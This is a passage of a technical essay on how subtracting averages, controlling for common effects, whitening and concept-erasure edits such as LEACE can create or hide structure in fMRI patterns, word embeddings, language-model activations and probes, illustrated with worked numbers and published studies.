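Brain researchers also remove an average when they study how a region responds to different kinds of pictures. For each condition, such as faces or houses, they record a response pattern with one number per voxel. They then correlate the patterns from one half of the scanning runs with those from the other. Some voxels respond strongly to every condition, which makes all the patterns look alike, so many researchers first subtract each voxel's average response over all conditions.

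In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated 100 voxels and two conditions, faces and houses. The face patterns from the two halves of the data correlated at 0.7. Every other pair correlated at 0.3, including the house patterns from the two halves, so the simulated region responded reliably to faces but had no response specific to houses. After mean-pattern subtraction, the correlation between faces and houses within the same half fell from 0.3 to -1.

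The comparison between halves also changed. If the patterns have equal variance, the algebra gives these values:

| Patterns compared across the two halves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faces with faces | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Houses with houses | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Faces with houses | 0.30 | -0.29 |

After centring, the region appears to respond as reliably to houses as to faces. With two conditions, the centred house pattern is the centred face pattern with its sign reversed, so any reliability in the face pattern also appears in the house pattern.

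After subtraction, activity patterns for faces still resemble each other more than they resemble those for houses, so a researcher can correctly say that the region distinguishes the two. Garrido and colleagues objected to two further inferences that some studies had drawn: that a positive correlation after subtraction shows a reliable signal for that condition, and that a negative one shows opposing patterns of activity. They also warned that subtraction can reorder the correlations, so that a different pair of conditions looks most alike. This is more likely when one condition varies much more than the rest.

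They advised skipping the step in most analyses. For cases where a large common pattern does interfere, they suggested a 2011 method by Diedrichsen and colleagues that estimates the common pattern and the condition-specific patterns together in one statistical model. The older practice has continued. For example, *The representation of shape and texture in category-selective regions of ventral-temporal cortex*, a 2022 study, subtracted the mean response across conditions before correlating patterns.

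### Removing a common effect

Removing a nuisance other than an average can also create opposites. Suppose a review's enthusiasm and level of detail are unrelated, but both make the review longer. Among reviews of the same length, the more enthusiastic ones will tend to give less detail, because enthusiasm accounts for more of their length. Correcting for length therefore makes enthusiasm and detail look like opposites.

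Statisticians call a common effect such as length a collider, because two causal arrows meet at it. Catalog of Bias' *Collider bias* gives a medical example from 1979, in which lung diseases and diseases of the bones and joints are separate reasons for going into hospital. Studying only hospital patients distorts the association between the two diseases. Studying the whole population and statistically controlling for hospitalisation would distort it too. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) points out that controlling for something the collider influences can have the same effect. In the reviews example, the number of paragraphs could be such a variable.

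The size of the effect follows from the formula for partial correlation, which is the correlation between x and y after linear regression has removed z from both:

r_xy·z = (r_xy - r_xz r_yz) / √((1 - r_xz²)(1 - r_yz²))

If enthusiasm and detail have zero correlation with each other and each correlates 0.6 with length, their partial correlation is -0.36/0.64, or -0.56.

The centring identity is a special case because each signal helps determine the average, which makes the average their common effect. If K independent signals have equal variance, each has a correlation of 1/√K with their average. Substituting this into the formula gives -(1/K)/(1 - 1/K) = -1/(K-1).

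If z is a common cause of x and y, the same formula can give the right answer. Suppose x and y each correlate 0.6 with z and are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate 0.36 with each other, and removing z correctly brings this to zero. A common cause can also hide an opposition between x and y. If z moves them in the same direction while something else moves them in opposite directions, the two effects can cancel and leave zero correlation. A partial correlation of -0.56 would then reflect a real opposition.

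In this last case, the three original correlations are exactly the same as for enthusiasm, detail and length, so a researcher can't tell the two situations apart from those correlations alone. The researcher also needs to know whether the nuisance causes the features or results from them. For text length, this can differ between datasets. A word limit shapes what a reviewer writes, but if there is no limit, the length depends on what the reviewer wants to write.

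### Whitening and the geometry of hierarchies

Whitening, an intermediate step in LEACE, centres the data and also equalises its variance in every direction. This tends to make vectors perpendicular, which led to a dispute over whether language models store hierarchies of concepts in a special geometric form.

The dispute concerned the last step of a language model, where every token y has a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding. The model takes the dot product of the final activation with each unembedding, and a larger dot product makes that token more likely to come next. One can stretch or skew the unembeddings without altering any prediction by making a compensating change to the activations. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the angles between unembeddings. For this reason, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening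 as a choice of metric, and any cosine similarity depends on that choice.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, chose the metric by a rule: concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, should be perpendicular. They estimated this metric by whitening the unembeddings. They then argued that adding an "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. It follows that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, and that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal":

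ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal - ℓ_animal) = 0

In tests on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, posted in December 2024, that the same geometry appears where it should not. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each made of around a hundred random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and found similar right angles. The right angles also appeared after they replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones. In a third test, words for joy were scattered around zero on a "sadness" axis, although one might expect them to be negative.

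They explain that whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, whatever they were before, if the space has at least as many dimensions as tokens. More exactly, whitening also subtracts the average, so every pair of K tokens ends with a cosine of -1/(K-1), which is practically zero for a large vocabulary. This does not apply exactly to Gemma-2B, which has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, but they add that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with cosines typically around 1/√2048, or 0.02.

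Perpendicular token vectors are enough to produce the hierarchical pattern. Let a, b and c be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the vector for an invented category be their average. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so the step from the category to a is perpendicular to the category. The same calculation works for the averages of any set of perpendicular token vectors and any subset of it, even if the groupings are meaningless.

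### Which findings survived the reply?

Kiho Park replied in the comments under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. He agreed that the first experiments had lacked sufficient baselines, but pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22. That is about ten times the size expected of random vectors, so the two emotions were neither perpendicular nor opposite. According to a comment there by one of the critics, Park's team argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so there was no reason to expect a negative cosine. The critics remained worried about what this would mean for steering.

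The revised paper by Park and colleagues added several controls, some more informative than others. In one, they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. They took this as evidence that high dimensionality alone did not explain the result. But if c and p are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between c - p and p is -0.71. Unrelated, perpendicular concepts would therefore also give a cosine far from zero, so the control does not rule out the critics' explanation.

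In a more informative control, the team shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which destroys the link between vector and meaning but keeps every child category inside its parent. The right angles remained, which confirms the critics' point about nested sets. The team then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. The trained unembeddings still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones gave about -0.2.

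That value is roughly what perpendicular tokens should produce. About 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's, and if tokens are perpendicular, these words have no component along the parent vector. If the vectors are plain averages and the parent category is twice as large as the child, the expected cosine is -0.24. This shift does not appear in the trained model because its parent vector also works for words left out of the estimate. Park and colleagues showed this by fitting a vector to 70% of a concept's words. The remaining 30% had scores close to those of members, but after shuffling, the scores fell to about zero.

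So the trained unembeddings do contain learned categories, and the reply was too sweeping if it meant that whitening explains everything. But the right angles add little evidence of learned categories. If a parent vector gives all its members the same score, including the members of any child category, it must be at a right angle to the step from parent to child.

The claim about simplices is weaker still, because any few points in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also found simplices. They were smaller than those for animals, so the size of a simplex may carry information that its shape does not.

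Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proposed a source for the learned part. They observed that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They fitted a curve to this decline, and vectors built from the curve alone reproduced the near-right angles between parents and children, even with the 70% samples. The curve also predicted that the leading principal components would separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later. Gemma's unembeddings matched this prediction much better than shuffled labels did, both with and without whitening.

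This makes it unlikely that whitening created the hierarchy. It also weakens the original interpretation, since Nava and Wyart needed only the statistics of which words appear together to explain it, with no mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Whitening can also make structure easier to find. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-style unembedding data with and without whitening. These networks rewrite each vector as a combination of a few learned features. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning.

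*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero dot products under the whitened metric as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, and larger values as a sign of remaining association. Given the experiments with nonsense categories, the larger values are more informative, because unrelated or invented concepts would usually give values near zero too.

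## When does removal uncover structure that was already there?

Whitening gave even nonsense categories a tidy geometry, so a tidy geometry after a removal is weak evidence that the structure was already in the model. Better evidence comes from something that played no part in the removal, such as human ratings, the model's mistakes or a new dataset. Several removals have passed such a check. Many of them addressed the same problem, that a few very large directions can dominate cosine similarity.

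### How a few directions take over

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, a 2018 paper, writes two unit vectors in terms of their principal components, with coefficients β_i and β'_i. Their cosine similarity is then a sum with one term per component:

cos = Σ β_i β'_i

If a few coefficients are much larger than the rest, their terms decide the result.

A direction with a large and nearly constant value makes every pair of vectors look alike, and mean-centring fixes this. Centring does not remove the effect of a direction with a large variance. Suppose a token's first coordinate is 10 or -10 and its second, which encodes meaning, is 1 or -1. Two tokens with the same meaning but opposite first coordinates have a cosine of -0.98, and two with opposite meanings but the same first coordinate have a cosine of 0.98. If all four combinations are equally common, the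 mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gives the two coordinates equal weight, and both cosines become 0. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves only meaning, so the cosine becomes 1 for the pair with the same meaning and -1 for the pair with opposite meanings.

### Top components of word embeddings

The best-known early success involved word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the vectors in every collection they tested shared a large common part, between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. Even after centring, which subtracts this common part, a few directions held much of the variance, and the top two partly encoded how common a word was.

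"All-but-the-Top" subtracts the mean from word embeddings and then projects out the top few principal components, about one for every hundred dimensions. It removes three from word2vec and two from GloVe, both widely used sets of 300-dimensional embeddings. The paper ranks pairs of words by cosine similarity and correlates this ranking with human similarity ratings. The correlation rose in 13 of 14 comparisons. For GloVe, it rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words but fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on the small RG65 set. The gains for word2vec were mostly around 0.01.

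The human ratings are good independent evidence because nobody used them to find the components. Mu and Viswanath also computed the components from the whole vocabulary, whereas an earlier method took its top direction from the same sentences it was tested on. They note that for a collection of headlines, that direction might encode what news articles have in common.

Other tests were less decisive. Accuracy on word analogies rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Mu and Viswanath attribute the small gain to the subtraction used to solve analogies, which already cancels much of what the vectors share. Text classification improved in 34 of 40 cases, but they tried removing different numbers of components and reported the best result, which favours their method.

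Researchers have since applied the method to newer models. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) applies the same formula to sentence vectors, and takes the components from the collection of sentences being processed. This brings back the risk that Mu and Viswanath avoided.

### Rogue dimensions in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, compute a different vector for a word each time it appears. Earlier work had found that in the later layers of several such models, almost any two words had a high cosine similarity, and these similarities barely matched human judgements. Those layers seemed to have lost general word meaning and specialised in the prediction task.

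Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few coordinates that they called rogue dimensions. For GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they split the average cosine between random tokens into the contributions of the 768 coordinates. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the total. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were always 180, two otherwise unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99.

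The rogue dimensions also determined which pairs looked most similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosine similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so the original cosines partly measured punctuation and position.

They then compared several corrections using human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving agreement in nearly every layer of every model. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had very high variance. Removing the top seven components usually helped, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After standardising, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. So the late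 layers did contain information about word meaning, and the apparent decline came from how researchers measured similarity.

As in the work on word embeddings, the correction did not use the ratings. But the ratings are for isolated words, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, and the result may not hold for what a layer encodes about one particular sentence.

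### Dominant dimensions can still matter

Rogue dimensions can affect a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. Across the models, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. But in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch between contribution to cosine similarity and effect on predictions was smaller in BERT's final layer.

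Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) gave further support to this objection in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They studied models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, and found that the dominant dimensions persisted and that a single one could sometimes be used to perform the task with little error. This is compatible with the earlier results for GPT-2 and XLNet, because a dimension that contributes little to predicting the next word may become important after fine-tuning on a task such as classifying reviews.

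This objection applies more strongly to deleting dimensions than to rescaling them. Standardising keeps every coordinate, so a linear probe can still use whatever a dominant dimension encodes, whereas projecting out a top component removes whatever that component encodes. Rescaling is therefore safer for studying overall similarity. If agreement with human ratings improves after a deletion, the deleted part was interfering with cosine similarity, but the model may still have used it.

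### An inflated measure of stability

A shared average can also distort comparisons between tools for studying a model. Two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features. Archetypal autoencoders are meant to be more stable. They restrict each feature to a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are the centres of clusters of activations.

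Researchers usually measure stability by matching each feature from one run with a feature from the other and averaging the cosine distances. *Ablating Archetypes* argues that this measure overstates stability when all the features lie near the same large average. Its main evidence is that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m. The drop was similar in an image model, from 0.298 to -0.001. Before centring, two cluster centres with nothing in common except the average would already look fairly similar. The 0.002 is less informative, because the centring identity puts the average cosine between 4,096 centred vectors of roughly equal length close to zero whatever they encode.

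The paper's main evidence against archetypal autoencoders comes from a different experiment, which would hold even if the criticism of cosine distance were wrong. In the original comparison, the archetypal runs started from identical features, so they agreed before any training. The paper tested ordinary autoencoders with the same kind of shared start, using centred activations throughout. In Pythia-160m, the distance between two runs was 0.112 for these autoencoders, compared with 0.170 for archetypal ones and 0.200 for ordinary ones with random starts. When both types started from random features, the ordinary ones also converged faster. Centring made the measure more trustworthy, but the shared starting point explains most of the reported stability.

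### Local interactions between concepts

In *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), centring reversed the sign of a correlation, and the model's errors helped to show which sign was right. The researchers wanted to predict which two-step questions Llama-3.2-3B would get wrong. One example is the birth year of the author of *1984*, which combines "author of *1984*" with "birth year of George Orwell". They expected more errors when the activations for the two steps had a large positive or negative cosine, because the two concepts would then interfere. They kept only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately.

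With raw activations, more interference went with more correct answers (a correlation of 0.178), the opposite of what Lu and colleagues had predicted. But the activations formed large clusters by type of prompt, and these clusters largely determined the cosines. After Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average, the correlation reversed to -0.210. They also scored how well interference ranked the failures ahead of the successes. A random ranking would score 0.784, the model's failure rate. The raw activations scored 0.778 and the centred ones 0.873.

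When Lu and colleagues looked at the raw data one pair of clusters at a time, they found that more interference already went with more errors within these groups. Pooling the groups had hidden the pattern because they differed in their typical cosines and in how hard their questions were. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A change of sign after processing would normally be a reason for suspicion, but this relation was present before any centring, which is unusually direct evidence that the removal revealed it.

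Lu and colleagues picked out the clusters in Llama by eye, so their choices could have favoured the hypothesis. For two other models they used an automatic clustering method, and the ranking again scored above chance, with 0.836 against 0.786 for OLMo-7B and 0.699 against 0.603 for Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations with individual answers were modest in all three models. They did not test whether altering the activations caused errors, so the evidence that interference predicts failure is stronger than the evidence that it causes failure.

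### Comparing two networks

The same problem arises when researchers test whether two networks have similar representations. They commonly give both networks the same inputs, record how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and correlate the two resulting tables. But two nearly identical photographs tend to produce similar activations in almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that even random networks could look very similar for this reason.

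Their correction makes a third table, of similarities between the inputs themselves, and uses linear regression to remove it from each network's table before comparing the two. With ordinary correlation, this amounts to the partial correlation given earlier. Suppose the two networks' tables correlate 0.7 with each other and each correlates 0.8 with the input table. The corrected similarity is

(0.7 - 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 - 0.8²) = 0.17

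The inputs affect both networks and neither network affects the inputs, so the inputs are a common cause. Removing their influence therefore avoids the false opposition that comes from removing a common effect.

Random networks provide a useful null test because they have learned nothing they could share. Cui and colleagues also found that, after the correction, similarity between networks agreed better with how related their training domains were and correlated better with accuracy on unfamiliar data. However, the corrected score measures something narrower. If two networks both learned to preserve the similarities between their inputs because this was useful, the regression removes that agreement too.

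### Parallelograms in activations

Word embeddings are known for analogies such as king - man + woman ≈ queen. The four words form a rough parallelogram because the vector from man to woman is nearly the same as the vector from king to queen. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such shapes among sparse autoencoder features and at first found mostly noise. They then examined the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2b for pairs of words with a known relation, such as a country and its capital.

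The parallelograms there were also poor, partly because of word length. In the model's first layer, the largest principal component of the differences between paired words mainly encoded the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the parallelogram those four words should have formed. After Li and colleagues removed such distractors, the parallelograms became much clearer and the differences formed tight clusters, one for each relation.

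This evidence is weaker than it looks because the distractors were removed with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes labelled groups and finds the directions in which the groups differ most compared with the spread inside each group. The labels were the relations themselves, so LDA was optimized to produce the same clusters that the plots then displayed. If there are fewer difference vectors than dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends all the vectors with the same label to a single point, with a different point for each label, even if the labels are shuffled.

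Li and colleagues do not describe a test on word pairs left out of the fit, which would have settled whether the structure was already there. They found that the relations were easier to separate in a middle layer than in the first one. The method's flexibility alone wouldn't explain this, since the layers have the same number of dimensions. The finding about word length is also safer than the rest, because the principal component was computed without the relation labels. Projecting out that component alone would be a cleaner test.

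Later work supports the general idea of parallelograms more than this particular demonstration. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested analogies between short sequences of digits, such as

(2 1 7) - (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) ≈ (2 5 7)

When the researchers ranked the candidates by cosine similarity, without first fitting a projection to the relations, the correct sequence came first 99.2% of the time. They explain this by supposing that a representation is a sum of parts, each standing for one item in one position. In the example, the parts for 3 in first place, 1 in second and 0 in third all cancel, leaving exactly the parts of (2 5 7).

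Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, collected human ratings of 4,048 word analogies. People preferred completions that came closer to a parallelogram in GloVe. When the researchers adjusted GloVe to make its parallelograms more exact, it predicted the ratings better. The human ratings provide an outside check that the Gemma result lacks, although they were compared with word embeddings and not the inside of a language model. Liu and colleagues also mention that in the classic test, the expected answer often comes first only because researchers exclude the three words in the question, one of which is closest to the predicted point.

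*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests why the first search found noise. It reports that autoencoders split a geometric structure across many small, partly redundant features, so the structure is hard to see in any one of them. A search among individual features could therefore miss parallelograms even if the activations contained them.

One way to avoid fitting the removal to the expected answer is to measure the nuisance separately. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, estimated it from paraphrases, which change the wording of a prompt but keep its meaning. They looked for directions v with a large ratio

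λ = (vᵀ S_change v) / (vᵀ S_paraphrase v)

where the two matrices record how activations vary when the meaning changes and when only the wording does. This closely resembles LDA, but the denominator now comes from variation that the researchers know to be irrelevant to meaning.

They report that changes of meaning lie largely outside the paraphrase directions. This alone is weak evidence, because a random vector in 2,000 dimensions has on average only 1% of its squared length inside a given 20-dimensional subspace. A small set of paraphrases will also miss many ways of rewording a text, and the method may then treat the directions for those rewordings as meaning. Altering the supposedly meaningful part of the activations affected the model's output, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that the model uses that part.

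### A truth direction and its negation-dependent partner

Probes for truth had a similar problem with negation. A classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true could fail on "Paris is not in France". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that truth occupied two dimensions, and that true and false statements separated along different directions depending on whether the statement contained a negation.

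Let τ be 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without negation and -1 for one with it. The two-part picture is then

h ≈ m + τ t_G + τp t_P

where m is an average, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the part that flips under negation. (In this formula t_G and t_P need not have length 1.) For statements without negation, true minus false gives 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones it gives 2(t_G - t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the former therefore mixes the two parts. If they are perpendicular and equally long, this probe is at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards. Averaging the two differences cancels t_P and leaves the general direction.

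Anyone can write two vectors as their average plus or minus half their difference, so this decomposition isn't a discovery by itself. The evidence is that the average, which is the general part, was large enough to be useful. If the two truth directions had been exact opposites, it would have been zero and there would have been no general direction. The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The resulting detector distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy. The result on lies is stronger support because such lies differ a lot from simple factual statements.

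A later paper, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), found that for facts Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, had learned, one direction was enough to separate true from false, and adding dimensions did not improve the separation. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because the two-part picture also predicts a single direction, t_G + t_P, when a dataset has no negated statements and p is therefore always 1. The two accounts would conflict only if one direction were still enough for a mixture of negated and ordinary statements.

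## When does removal hide the thing being studied?

Averaging the two truth directions preserved the general part, but projecting out the part that flips under negation would have removed some of the general part if the two overlapped. Two directions can overlap because of how the model represents the features, but a dataset can also make them overlap when the model represents the features separately.

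### Overlapping directions

If the target direction u and the nuisance direction v have cosine ρ, projecting out v leaves a fraction 1 - ρ² of u's squared length, as given earlier. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0.6), then ρ = 0.8 and the projection leaves (0, 0.6), which has 36% of u's squared length and 60% of its length.

How much this harms a probe depends on what else varies. Suppose the activations of texts with and without the target differ by two units along u, on top of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe has an AUC of 0.92 before the projection and 0.80 after it. But if the nuisance makes activations vary enormously along v, the best probe already gives v almost no weight, so projecting v out barely lowers its AUC.

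An oblique projection can delete v and keep u whole:

h' = h - v [(v - ρu)·h] / (1 - ρ²)

The oblique edit leaves u unchanged and maps v to zero. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that every linear edit with these two properties must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 - ρ²), which is 1.67 at ρ = 0.8 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. In the example, ρ = 0.8, so u is 0.8 of v plus 0.6 of a perpendicular direction. Because the edit removes v, it must produce all of u from the perpendicular part, and it stretches everything else along that direction, including noise, by the same factor. A probe retrained after the edit would therefore still have an AUC of 0.80.

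If ρ is 1 or -1, no linear edit can keep one feature and delete the other. *Hidden not Deleted* tested this case in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input had 16 features and the hidden layer had only four dimensions, so the features had to share directions. The researchers placed features A and B in exactly opposite directions and then tried to remove B from 30 trained networks:

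| Edit | AUC of the output for B | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train only B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both linear edits removed B but more than doubled the error on A. A network that always output zero for A would have had an error of 0.0413, given A's frequency and size, so the edits left nothing useful of A in the output. Training only B's output did not change the hidden layer, so it preserved A but also left B in that layer.

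The researchers imposed this geometry, but networks can also learn it. When the directions were learned, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks if they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 if they never occurred together. These networks are tiny, so the rates may not carry over to language models. Still, the result suggests that mutually exclusive features are especially likely to share an axis, and researchers often want to separate such features.

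### Associated labels

Removing one feature can also remove part of another, even when the model stores them in perpendicular directions. Suppose reviews have activations (s, l), where s is 1 for positive reviews and -1 for negative ones, and l is 1 for long reviews and -1 for short ones. If half the reviews are positive, and 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones are long, then the average long review is (0.6, 1) and the average short one is (-0.6, -1). The difference between these averages, (1.2, 2), has a cosine of 0.51 with the sentiment direction, so removing it as the length direction also removes some of the sentiment.

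The general formula shows where the overlap comes from. Let T be the target label and N the nuisance label, both 0 or 1, and let q be the share of items with T = 1. Write c_1 and c_0 for the covariance between activation and nuisance among items with T = 1 and T = 0, μ_1 and μ_0 for the average activations of these two classes, and r_1 and r_0 for the share of each class that has the nuisance. Then

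Cov(h, N) = q c_1 + (1 - q) c_0 + q(1 - q)(r_1 - r_0)(μ_1 - μ_0)

The last term is a multiple of the target's difference of means. It grows with the association between the labels, and LEACE has to remove it along with the rest.

In a two-dimensional toy example, He and colleagues illustrate the consequences. The table gives a numerical version using the reviews, with the first coordinate shown after LEACE and after an edit that removes only the length differences among reviews with the same sentiment. The second coordinate adds no information, because after either edit it is zero or a fixed multiple of the first.

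| Review | Share of reviews | Original | After LEACE | After removal within each sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Positive, short | 10% | (1, -1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Negative, long | 10% | (-1, 1) | -1.6 | -1 |
| Negative, short | 40% | (-1, -1) | -0.4 | -1 |

After LEACE, long and short reviews both average zero, as linear guardedness requires. But among positive reviews, the short ones now score 1.6 and the long ones 0.4, so anyone who knows a review's sentiment can infer its length, which is the conditional leakage mentioned earlier. The gap between a typical positive review, which is long, and a typical negative one, which is short, has also shrunk from 2 to 0.8, while the gap between a short positive review and a long negative one has grown to 3.2. With some noise in the activations, a probe would mainly confuse the typical reviews.

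The within-sentiment edit leaves positive and negative reviews fully separated and hides differences in length among reviews of the same sentiment. Long reviews still score higher on average, but only because more of them are positive.

He and colleagues prove that no linear edit can avoid this choice. Take any linear score whose average depends on the target but, among items with the same target label, not on the nuisance. Call its averages for the two target classes g_1 and g_0. Let β be the share of long reviews that are positive minus the share of short reviews that are positive, here 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. The average score of long reviews then exceeds that of short ones by

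β(g_1 - g_0)

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, g_1 must equal g_0, and the score contains no linear signal about the target. So when the target and nuisance labels are associated, any edit that guards the nuisance both globally and within each target label must delete the linear target signal, whatever algorithm is used.

Nonlinear methods face a similar limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edit that removes all information about the nuisance can keep at most H(h|N) bits of information about the original activation, where H(h|N) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the nuisance is known. By the same reasoning, the edit can keep at most H(T|N) bits about the target label. In the example, the sentiment label contains 1 bit of information, of which at most 0.72 bits can survive. If 90% of positive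 reviews and 10% of negative ones were long, the limit would be 0.47 bits.

### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested the theory on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They were concerned with privacy, since a hospital might want to share the vectors that an image model computes from its X-rays, so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without disclosing which patients have a chest tube. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with these tubes, so the two labels are strongly associated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, which makes β about 0.77.

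The table gives AUCs for linear classifiers. TC-LEACE (Task-Conditional LEACE), the researchers' own method, removes the nuisance within each target label.

| Comparison | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung against no collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
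| Tube against no tube, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE did the most damage to the typical cases, as it did in the reviews. Before the edit, a collapsed lung was easier to detect when the patient had a tube, and afterwards it was much harder. Some of this information survived, since a small neural network's AUC for collapsed lung fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. But a researcher using only a linear probe might still conclude that the image model represented collapsed lungs poorly.

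The tubes also remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Some of this leakage could come from applying LEACE to patients outside the fitting data, so He and colleagues refitted the edits on the images they released. A small amount of leakage remained, as the theorem predicts. A linear classifier reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

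The other test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. It covered 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. Most of the pairs were weakly associated, and LEACE had little effect on probe performance. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it lowered a linear probe's AUC by 0.03 to 0.04, counting only comparisons between faces that differed in the nuisance attribute.

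He and colleagues can also estimate the damage in advance. If a probe separates the target classes by Δ standard deviations among items with the same nuisance value, the AUC for typical pairs after global removal should be about

Φ((1 - β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.6, the AUC for typical pairs falls from 0.92 to 0.71, while for atypical pairs it rises to 0.99. On CelebA, estimates from the unedited vectors were within about 0.003 of the actual loss on average. On the X-rays, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from pairs that differed in the nuisance, and the actual loss was 0.128. A researcher can therefore check whether a planned removal is likely to be expensive before carrying it out.

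### Removing the nuisance within each label

TC-LEACE estimates the covariance between activation and nuisance separately in each target class, which gives c_1 and c_0. It then uses LEACE's whitening procedure to remove both with the smallest possible change to the activations. The researcher needs target and nuisance labels to fit the edit, but can then apply the same formula to every activation without labels. Klein's within-class projection from the first section also achieves linear guardedness within each class, but it usually changes the activations more.

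What remains after TC-LEACE satisfies

Cov(h', N) = (r_1 - r_0) Cov(h', T)

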